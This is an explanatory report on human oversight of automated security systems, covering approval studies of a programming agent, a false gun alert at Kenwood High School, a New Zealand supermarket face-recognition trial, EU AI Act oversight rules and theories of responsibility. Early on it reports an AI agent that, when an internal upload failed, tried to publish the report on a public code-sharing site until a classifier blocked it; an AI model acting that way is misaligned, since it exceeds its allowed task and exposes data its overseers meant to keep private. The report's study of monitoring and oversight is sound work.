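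Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for an artificial setting alone to explain. It is strong evidence against asking people to approve a long stream of routine commands, but not against human review of rare and serious decisions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

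Users of the same programming agent reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is probably part of the explanation, since a plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes a goal that users can compare with what they wanted. A single command arrives in the middle of the work, and refusing it delays the rest.

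But the two percentages could differ even if users reviewed plans and commands equally carefully, because plans contain more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as that it is too long, uses the wrong software library or doesn't match the request. If 3% of commands deserved rejection and users rejected exactly those, their review of commands would be perfect. To compare users' vigilance, researchers would have to hide a dangerous step in some plans and count how many users noticed it.

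Reviewing plans also can't catch a danger that arises later. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Approving the original plan would have been reasonable. A classifier stopped the attempt to publish because it checked each action as it came.

A hospital could use both kinds of review. An administrator would approve the plan for moving patient records to a new server, and software would check each command. Any command that sent data outside the hospital would go back to the administrator, who would have few enough decisions to consider each one properly.

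### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Reviewers at a school district in Maryland made the right decision in about two minutes, and police still pointed guns at a pupil. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

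| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station because it is after hours |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

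Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident. According to The Baltimore Banner, the alert went to 15 people, ten of them from the police department. The principal received it as a text message, opened the link and paused the video to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

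Under the district's procedure, only the safety office decides whether to call the police about an alert. Other staff receive alerts "for awareness", and the procedure depends on them not acting on what they see. But most people would feel obliged to act if they saw what may be a pupil with a gun, and a principal who can't reach the safety office will probably call for help.

The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the inspector general could not verify this because there were no attendance records. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, and recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Training might have reminded the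 principal to check for a cancellation. Displaying the word "cancelled" across the image would have been more reliable, because the principal was already looking at the image.

The Baltimore Banner reported in October that school officials and the company had said the technology worked as intended. That is a fair description of the software and the reviewers. Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, of which fewer than 1% required a call to the police, and the review filters out the rest. At Kenwood the reviewers did their job, but their decision had no effect on the people who acted.

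The inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased against Black pupils like Allen, because it analyzes objects and movement and doesn't use race. That finding doesn't establish whether the software raises false alarms equally often for people of different skin tones, which would have to be tested. It also doesn't show whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, as Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked.

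### Face matches in New Zealand supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative, tested live facial recognition in 25 shops from February to September 2024. The cameras compared each visitor with the shop's own watchlist of people who had been violent or committed other serious offences there. Staff were supposed to act on an alert only after two trained colleagues had checked it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* reports that the system made about 226 million face scans and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208, or 69%.

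That is about 70 alerts per shop in seven months, or one every three days. Reviewers had a far lighter workload than staff in a security operations centre, so alert fatigue is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

The reported number of those mistakes kept growing. In September 2024 the company acknowledged one misidentification and four cases in which staff could identify the customer only by speaking to them, according to 1News' *Foodstuffs claims success in facial recognition trial* (2024). That December, RNZ (2024) reported that an independent evaluator had found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, and that staff had asked two of the nine to leave. The Privacy Commissioner's inquiry later estimated that the checking process had failed up to 13 times.

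Mary Sagen, a critic of the trial, puts the number of potential failures at 117. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, adds up four groups from the inquiry's report:

- up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without the two-person check, or learned afterwards that they had the wrong person
- 70 in which the shop's notes don't make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff approached them
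- 31 in which staff did approach the person but recorded no result for the match
- 3 in which the notes are unclear on both the status of the match and any approach.

Most of the 117 cases therefore reflect gaps in the records, not proven mistakes. Some or none of the 104 unclear cases may have involved an innocent shopper. Sagen is right that the company can't rule it out, because its shops did not write down what happened.

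Foodstuffs said in *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* that it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". This can't describe the software alone, since staff did not confirm 31% of its alerts. It is closer to the combined record of the software and staff. About half of all alerts led to an approach, and nine of those roughly 870 approaches were mistakes, an error rate of about 1%. On those figures, the human check may have kept staff from confronting hundreds more people over unconfirmed matches.

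The reliability of two checkers is harder to judge because the group of up to 13 cases includes both shops that skipped the check and shops that may have done it and still identified the wrong person. If most of the mistakes came from skipped checks, the rule is sound and managers need to enforce it. But if two people looked carefully and agreed on the wrong person, the shops need better images or a different rule.

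One of the people misidentified was a Māori woman whom staff barred from a supermarket in Rotorua even though she showed identification, according to Consumer NZ. She took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that the evaluator attributed all nine mistakes to human error. But human error was only the last step. In one serious case, a poor-quality watchlist image was one of four contributing factors, and the company had not checked for such images before the trial began, according to Sagen's account of the inquiry's report.

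After two misidentifications that harmed people, Foodstuffs raised its facial recognition match threshold from 90% to 92.5%, improved the watchlist images, changed the rules for checking alerts and retrained staff. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's finding that no further harmful incidents followed. Because there were so few incidents and the company made several changes at once, it is impossible to tell which changes helped.

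The commissioner concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The evaluator estimated that it cut serious harm in the shops by 16%, with half of that reduction coming from approaches to people on the watchlist and half from deterrence. But the evaluator also thought facial recognition had most likely increased the chance of mistaken approaches, because approaches had increased.

The current rules are stricter than the trial's. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets the threshold at 93% and requires two authorised staff to check each person before adding them to a watchlist, and to check each match afterwards. Staff also review watchlist entries every quarter and remove those with poor images or too many false alerts. Checking entries is a better use of reviewers' time than checking matches alone, because a blurred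 photograph can cause false alerts for as long as it stays on the list.

### The two-person rule in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, contains a similar rule. Its fifth paragraph, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bars an organisation from acting on an identification by certain biometric systems until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises this as a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance. Other parts of the article impose wider duties on designers and users.

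The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027 because the EU has postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Both the European rule and the New Zealand one set a number of reviewers, but two reviewers are much better than one only if they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same false match only 1% of the time. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 10%.

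Reviewers who work independently still make some of the same mistakes, because face-matching software tends to produce false matches between people who look alike, such as brothers. Requiring two reviewers to confirm each match also increases the number of missed matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, and their errors are independent, the pair will reject 19% of them.

The word "separately" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act might mean that each reviewer must decide without knowing the other's answer, or only that both must check the match apart from the software. The Act's introductory notes, also on Mishcon de Reya's site, say that the two people may come from the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. A shop could therefore pair a guard with the colleague who received the alert. For real protection, each of them should record an answer before they talk.

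The Act allows EU or national lawmakers to waive the rule requiring two checks in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match can do more harm in these areas than in a shop, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. But a police officer working alone at night may have no colleague available to make the second check.

Article 14(5) would not have covered the alert at Kenwood even if the school had been in Europe, because Omnilert was being used to detect guns, not to identify people. The district still had three reviewers, more than the Act would require, and they assessed the alert correctly.

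### What reviewers need

**Authority.** A reviewer must be able to stop the action without asking permission. EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020 after the pandemic had closed schools. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even reviewers with formal power may be afraid to overrule a system in case it turns out to be right. An organisation that disciplines analysts for wrongly dismissing an alert, but never for wrongly confirming one, should expect them to confirm nearly everything.

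The hospital can work out in advance how much time its reviewers need. If the detector produces 92 hours of review work a day and the analysts have 24 hours between them, the manager has to hire more people, make the detector stricter about what it flags, or let software close some types of alert. Asking the analysts to work faster only hides the shortage. Results from longer sessions in Anthropic's study suggest that breaks and changes of task might help, though the study didn't test either.

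Reviewers need to know the system's typical mistakes and what its scores mean. The EDPS recommends showing them a confidence score and the reasons for each result, but a guard may misread a 93% match as a 93% chance that this is the right person. In the New Zealand trial, only matches above 90% or 92.5% raised an alert, and staff confirmed 69% of those alerts. Telling guards that about three alerts in ten were not confirmed would be more useful than showing them the score. Managers can also plant known false matches among the real alerts to see whether reviewers catch them.

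A reviewer who sees only what the software used will tend to repeat its mistakes. A guard comparing a blurred watchlist photograph with a shopper's face has no better evidence than the software had. The shopper's name, her identification or a colleague who remembers the original incident would provide an independent check. A woman in Rotorua offered such evidence and staff still barred her, so the rules must also specify what staff should do when a person's documents contradict the match.

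Everyone who received an alert should also receive its cancellation, in the same place and at least as prominently. Sending the alert only to the reviewers at first is safer still. At Kenwood this would have kept the alert from the principal, though it would also delay a warning to the school if a gun were real. Police dispatchers need a way to learn that the reviewers have cancelled an alert, since a worried staff member may call after the review has ended.

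Few organisations will meet all five conditions for every decision. EDPS proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should assume the system is deciding by itself and design its safeguards accordingly. A hospital with three exhausted analysts should plan as if nobody were checking the alerts, and ask which of the system's actions would still be acceptable.

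### Levels of autonomy for five actions

The choice between prior approval (human in the loop), supervision (human on the loop) and full automation depends on whether the action can be undone, how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly the action must be taken, and how much reasonable people disagree about what is right. The table applies these criteria to five actions. The oversight levels in it are a recommendation and not part of any standard.

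| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if the system is wrong | Time available | Ethical uncertainty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email attachment identical to known malware | Yes, by releasing it | A delayed document | Seconds | Low | Human out of the loop, with a simple way to request release |
| Disconnect an office laptop that is rapidly encrypting files | Yes, by reconnecting it | Lost working time | Seconds | Low | Human on the loop |
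| Open an unconscious patient's record to a nurse from another ward | No, because she can't unsee it | Loss of privacy | Minutes | Low in a genuine emergency | Human on the loop, who can end the access |
| Approach a shopper after a face match | Only partly | Humiliation, or a ban from a food shop | Minutes | High | Human in the loop, with two independent checks |
| Send armed police to a school after a gun alert | No | Injury or death | A minute or two | Moderate | Human in the loop, with reviewers always on duty |

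The level of review depends on more than one criterion. Opening the patient's record is irreversible, which is normally a reason to require approval first, but delay could kill him. The decision has to account for the harm of not acting as well as the harm of acting wrongly. At the school, either mistake could be fatal, but a person should still approve the call because most alerts are false and the reviewers at Kenwood needed only about two minutes.

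The same action may need different levels of human review depending on whom it affects. Disconnecting an office laptop interrupts someone's work for an hour, but disconnecting a computer that runs an intensive-care monitor could endanger a patient. A hospital needs a list of the devices that software must not disconnect without approval, and someone has to update it as equipment moves around the building.

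Ethical uncertainty differs from the other criteria because checking individual matches can't settle whether a supermarket should have a watchlist at all. A guard who thinks the policy is wrong should be able to raise this with the policy owner instead of quietly rejecting matches.

An automated security system can't be relied on to hand difficult cases to a person, so the conditions for doing so should be explicit. EDPS warns that a program may not detect when a case exceeds its abilities, and that even when it detects uncertainty, it may have no instruction to involve a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A hospital might similarly require an analyst to take over once the software has disconnected five devices in ten minutes, because that many at once suggests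 either a serious attack or a serious fault in the detector.

### Attacks that are faster than people

Some security engineers would object that every human approval step gives attackers more time. Attackers use automated tools, and a program that steals passwords or encrypts files can do most of its damage before an analyst opens the alert.

The objection is right about the first step of a response. It makes little sense to wait for approval to disconnect a laptop that is encrypting files when someone can easily reconnect it. But that doesn't justify acting on every alert. With the detector from the start of this section, automatic disconnection would cut off about 1,000 harmless devices a day to stop 99 attacks. Even the stricter setting would cut off about 100 harmless devices. Acting without approval calls for a much higher threshold than alerting an analyst does, so the hospital should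 set two thresholds. The software would disconnect a device that scores above the higher one and alert an analyst to a device that scores between them.

Speed matters less once a suspicious laptop has been disconnected from the network. An analyst can then take an hour to find out whether its owner opened an infected attachment or was running a legitimate backup program. Wiping the machine, suspending the owner or reporting him to the police can wait for that answer. Only the disconnection is urgent, so urgency doesn't justify automating the other steps along with it.

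Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. If a hospital's software locks any account after several failed logins, an attacker who knows the doctors' usernames can lock them all out by typing wrong passwords. The faster and more drastic the response, the more damage an attacker can do by provoking it. Limiting how many accounts the software may lock at once reduces this risk, but it also slows the response to a real attack on many accounts.

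Cases are hardest when delay and a mistaken response could both cause irreversible harm. A school might lock its doors as soon as a gun alert arrives and let the reviewers decide whether to call the police. A single lockdown may do little harm and is easy to reverse, but Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of alerts, and locking pupils in each time would frighten them and perhaps teach them to ignore the procedure.

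When there is no time for a person to decide, the policy owner has to decide in advance what the software may do, to which devices and for how long. Suppose a hospital's security software disconnects a laptop at 3 a.m. and no analyst responds within half an hour. Ending the block automatically would mean an attacker only has to wait, but continuing it would keep an innocent user cut off. The hospital can reasonably leave an office laptop blocked until morning. For a computer on a ward, it should call a second analyst, who needs to be on the rota before the attack begins.

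## Accountability for automated security decisions

A rota listing which analyst the hospital calls at 3 a.m. doesn't determine who should answer for a mistaken lockout. People use "responsible" in at least four senses in such a case, and a different person may be responsible in each.

### One lockout and four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a hospital's software scores each login for signs of a stolen password. The vendor releases an update that treats logins from a new phone as highly suspicious, and mentions this only near the end of the release notes. The hospital's policy owner has adopted a rule that the software locks an account when a login scores above 90 and an analyst approves. She knows analysts have 79 seconds per alert because the board turned down her request for more staff. On a Saturday night, a pharmacist logs in from a new phone. The analyst sees a score of 96 with no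 reasons given and approves the lock. The pharmacist can't release a prescription for two hours, while a patient waits in pain.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The vendor, the policy owner, the board and the analyst all contributed, since a different choice by any of them might have kept the account open. The pharmacist also contributed by buying a phone, but nobody would blame her for that.

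Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. It normally requires that a person could have known what might happen and had some control over it. The analyst had little chance to know and little control. The vendor's staff who buried the warning seem more blameworthy, and so does the policy owner if she kept the rule knowing how little time her analysts had. How much blame the board deserves depends on what she told it when she asked for staff.

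Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. It comes with a person's position, so someone can be accountable without deserving blame. The policy owner has to explain the lockout to the board even if she did her job well, and the board may have to explain it to a health regulator. The vendor has to explain it to the hospital only if the contract or the law requires it.

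Legal liability determines whom a court can order to pay or a regulator can punish. In many countries employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the patient would probably claim against the hospital rather than the analyst. The hospital might then try to recover the money from the vendor, but the vendor's contract may well limit how much it has to pay.

### The responsibility gap

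The vendor, the policy owner and the analyst might each say that they could not have foreseen what the software would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a general argument out of this reply in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can fully predict or control them.
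3. For some of the harm these machines do, nobody therefore meets the condition.
4. The machines can't bear responsibility themselves.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

His argument doesn't apply to fixed rules, because any engineer can read the rule that opens personnel files between 07:00 and 20:00 and predict what it will do at 02:40. It applies much better to a model that keeps learning each employee's habits.

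People can be responsible for a mistake without having predicted that particular mistake. A woman who lets a dangerous dog run loose can't know whom it will bite, but she is to blame when it bites someone. The policy owner likewise knows that any detector will lock out some innocent people. She can estimate how many, and she can set up a telephone line that restores access at night. This reasoning works well for ordinary errors. It is weaker when software fails in a way nobody had reason to expect, although that may simply be bad luck, as when a well-maintained lift breaks down.

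Lawmakers can also make a company pay for harm without proof of fault. That would compensate the patient, but Matthias was also writing about blame, and a payment doesn't show that anyone deserved it.

Other philosophers question how much the gap matters. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ways of holding people responsible are varied enough to cope with these machines. For instance, the hospital's board can require the policy owner to explain and change the rule without first proving that she deserves punishment. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepts that there are gaps but welcomes some of them because they can relieve people of the burden of choosing when every option is seriously bad. Analysts might welcome that relief, but vendors might also welcome it as a way to avoid answering questions.

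In rare cases, it may be unavoidable that no one is morally to blame for what the software does. The hospital can still make someone accountable by deciding, before it switches the software on, who will have to explain what it does.

### Moral crumple zones

After an accident, organisations usually find somebody to blame, often the person who was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, much of the public discussion focused on operators' mistakes, although the design of the automation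 had shaped what they could see and do.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face match. All three companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation, as did the police chief, who said facial recognition had not failed. The force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Police leaders and the vendors, not the detective, had chosen to use it in the US city with the largest share of Black residents.

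The officers still deserve some blame, since they relied on a match that was clearly wrong. Holding the chief to account doesn't mean excusing the detective. The same caution applies to the mistaken approaches in New Zealand supermarkets, which the trial's evaluator attributed to human error. Before disciplining anyone, an organisation should ask what that person could have done differently with the time, information and authority they had.

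### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have found that working with a machine can shift blame toward or away from the person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

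Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that the involvement of a machine can also reduce the blame people receive. Pairs of strangers talked through a messaging app, in some cases with replies suggested by AI. When the conversation went badly, people held their partner less responsible if the app had been suggesting replies.

People may blame a machine when it seems to have pushed someone into a choice, but blame the person when he missed a chance to stop the machine's mistake. If so, the analyst who approved the lockout is likely to get the blame. But neither experiment involved security staff, and imagined crashes are a poor guide to how people at a hospital would treat a colleague.

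Automation may also change how the people in charge behave. Green cites research in which automation weakened operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but most cheated when they could give software a broad goal, such as maximising profit, and let it report for them. A manager who tells a vendor to "cut fraud losses" without specifying whom the software may block can similarly avoid knowing what it does on their behalf.

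### Measuring a person's causal share

A hospital might want to know how much its reviewers really affect the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a result. The entropy of a result X is

`H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)`

where p(x) is the probability of each possible result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has an entropy of zero.

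Their measure of the human share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the machine sensed, inferred and recommended, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. Where a person sees the machine's recommendation Y and then makes the final choice X, the formula becomes

`human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)`

The share is 0 if we can always predict the choice from the recommendation, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help us predict the choice at all.

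Take an analyst who makes 1,000 decisions about suspicious accounts and follows the software 98% of the time:

| | Analyst locks the account | Analyst leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends locking | 490 | 10 |
| Software recommends leaving it open | 10 | 490 |

- She locks half of the accounts, so H(X) = 1 bit.
- Once we know the recommendation, the uncertainty that remains is H(X|Y) = −0.98 log2 0.98 − 0.02 log2 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits.
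- Her share is 0.14 ÷ 1, or about 14%.

The result is not the percentage of outcomes that she changed, which is 2%.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simulated weapon system in which a rational operator always made the final decision. The operator's share of responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as he was at telling targets from harmless objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. His share rose when he valued the possible outcomes very differently from the machine's designers, because he then had reason to ignore its advice. The share was the same whether he had to approve each action or could only stop it. But the model leaves out time, which matters a great deal when software acts within seconds.

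The share can't measure fault. An analyst who approves everything unread has a share of zero, and so does one who investigates each case thoroughly and finds the software was right. An analyst who tosses a coin has a share of 100%. One who does the opposite of every recommendation has a share of zero, because we can predict her choices perfectly. Yet she has turned every correct recommendation into a mistake. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused the lockout on Saturday night. Douer and Meyer themselves distinguish causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility, and from the duties that come with a role.

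Douer and Meyer's measure of a person's share of influence over outcomes is still useful as a warning. A hospital could calculate its analysts' share from its records, although it would have to recalculate after each major update because the model assumes a stable system. If the share is near zero, and the analysts also approve false alerts that a manager has planted, the hospital has reviewers in name only. Douer and Meyer warn that such people may face legal claims, and blame themselves, for outcomes they barely influenced. They find that people contribute significantly only when they add something the machine lacks, such as another source of information.

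### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green reaches a similar conclusion by examining the rules that governments have written. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, and found three approaches:

- 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means
- 14 stress that staff keep their discretion
- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

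Green thinks all three fail. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule the software, and he cites evidence that they usually don't. Police in London judged live face matches correct three times as often as the matches actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States overruled advice to release defendants and detained too many. None of the documents precisely defines "meaningful" involvement. Several recommend explaining the software's reasoning to reviewers, but experiments have found that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

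Green's second objection is that these rules give false assurance. Officials approve a doubtful system because a person will check it, and then blame that person when the system does harm. In his view, an agency that considers an algorithm too unreliable to use without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it.

Green's evidence dates from before 2022 and comes largely from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Anthropic's later study of dangerous commands supports him on routine approvals. But he also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overruled many of the tool's errors, and the New Zealand supermarket staff probably prevented many wrongful approaches. Reviewers seem to do better when they have few cases and can check something the software can't. Green also reports that they can do better if they record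 a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion.

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first write a report justifying its use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. It would consider whether the use is acceptable at all, how much individual judgement the decision requires and how reliable the software is. If the agency wants people to oversee the software, it would have to test whether they can, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. It would also need a plan to monitor how staff use the software. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance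 technology.

This would make the leaders who choose a system accountable for it. Before relying on analysts to judge a login in 79 seconds, the hospital would have to test whether they can. But elected councils can also approve bad systems, and a supermarket has no council. Its board could review a similar report, although shoppers can't vote the board out. Tests also take time, which is a reason to reserve them for high-stakes decisions, as Green does.

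### Reasons to keep a named decision-maker

Green opposes letting governments leave every decision to software, and there are good reasons to keep a particular person in charge. The pharmacist needs someone who can listen to her and restore her access. A person can be questioned, give reasons and lose their job over a bad decision, so they have a reason to take care. If no particular person is responsible, the vendor can blame the hospital's settings while the hospital blames the vendor's model.

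These reasons support holding someone accountable, but not necessarily the analyst. She can fairly answer for whether she read the alert. The policy owner should answer for the rule and the threshold, and the board for refusing to pay for more staff. If the hospital held the policy owner accountable for everything, she too could take the blame for failures she had little control over.

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein asks why laws still require human oversight when studies consistently find that it doesn't improve performance. He concludes that oversight works as a management tool, which organisations use to balance efficiency against compliance and to distribute accountability and liability. The law may treat the overseer as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input", and the role affects both what the overseer can do and who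 is accountable for the result.

In security work, an analyst who must sign every lockout resembles a final decision-maker, and one who watches the software and can stop it resembles an operator. A worker at an outside firm who checks alerts for the vendor is closer to a supply chain input, and may never learn which hospital the alerts came from. If Goldenfein is right, organisations won't drop overseers just because evidence shows that they miss mistakes, because overseers are useful in other ways. Using oversight to distribute liability isn't necessarily cynical, but it becomes unfair when the liability goes to people who lack the power to prevent the harm.

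### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in addition to the two-person check on face matches. According to the text published by the European Commission, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

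The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must inform employees before using a high-risk system at work, and in many cases tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. Police who use facial recognition on recorded images to search for a suspect generally need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

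A deployer that gave its overseers 79 seconds per alert would struggle to argue that they had the necessary support. But neither article entitles overseers to a say in the threshold or the watchlist. The AI Act also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but research that Green cites found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers, because the bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it.

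These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list of high-risk areas, which includes remote face matching, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A high-risk system in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

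The exemption for older systems could discourage revision. A shop that redesigns its 2026 face-matching system to treat people more fairly may have to meet all the new duties, which it would avoid by leaving the system unchanged. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, says a provider that sells one lawful unit before the deadline may keep selling the same model under the old rules, and recommends this to businesses as a strategic opportunity. Changing a threshold or deleting names from a watchlist would probably not count as a significant design change, so the law shouldn't deter a policy owner from smaller corrections.

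### Security systems outside the high-risk rules

These duties don't apply to many common security systems. The Act covers only software that "infers" how to produce its output, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so it doesn't cover an engineer's fixed rule about office hours. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

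For cameras and other biometric systems, the main question is whether the software identifies people without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives examples:

- Matching a burglary suspect's face from a private security camera is high-risk.
- Checking an employee's face at a secure door is not.
- Checking visitors against a list of banned fans at a stadium gate is not, because they step in front of the camera to get in.
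- Using cameras in the stadium's walls to identify offenders after an incident is high-risk.

A supermarket that scans everyone who walks in, as in the New Zealand trial, would probably fall under the high-risk rules. If it made customers stop at a gate instead, it might argue that the gate was access control, even though the watchlist and the harm from a false match would be the same.

The Act's introductory notes, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exclude biometric systems from the high-risk class if they are used solely for cybersecurity and the protection of personal data. Under other notes, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so software that blocks malware or ranks alerts is normally outside the high-risk class too. But if a company also uses the software to evaluate how its employees behave, it may fall under a separate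 entry on the list of high-risk uses, which covers the monitoring of workers.

The Act's list includes software that rates people's creditworthiness but exempts software that detects financial fraud. A bank can therefore freeze a customer's account because fraud-detection software flagged it, without the oversight that the Act would require for refusing her a loan. A public agency that uses AI to decide whether to withdraw someone's welfare benefits has no such exemption, even if it is looking for fraud.

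### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may help the bank's customer more. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

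The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's restrictions on automated decisions. It generally permits significant automated decisions, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it.

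Green's objection to the word "solely" applies to both laws, but courts and regulators have made evasion harder. Under European and British guidance, a token human check is not enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A similar argument might succeed against a company whose analyst follows the software 98% of the time, if she has no real opportunity to disagree.

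Most security decisions probably fall outside these rules because their effects are too small. Losing access to a work account for two hours would seldom qualify, while a frozen bank account or a dismissal might. The hospital case also shows a limit in the law's design. The software made its decision about the pharmacist, so she would have the right to contest it, although the patient suffered most. Police forces follow separate rules with similar restrictions.

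### The duties of boards under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive puts more direct pressure on the hospital's board. It sets minimum cybersecurity standards for organisations in important sectors, including health, energy and transport. Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026) explain in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* that member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024 and that national laws set out the specific duties.

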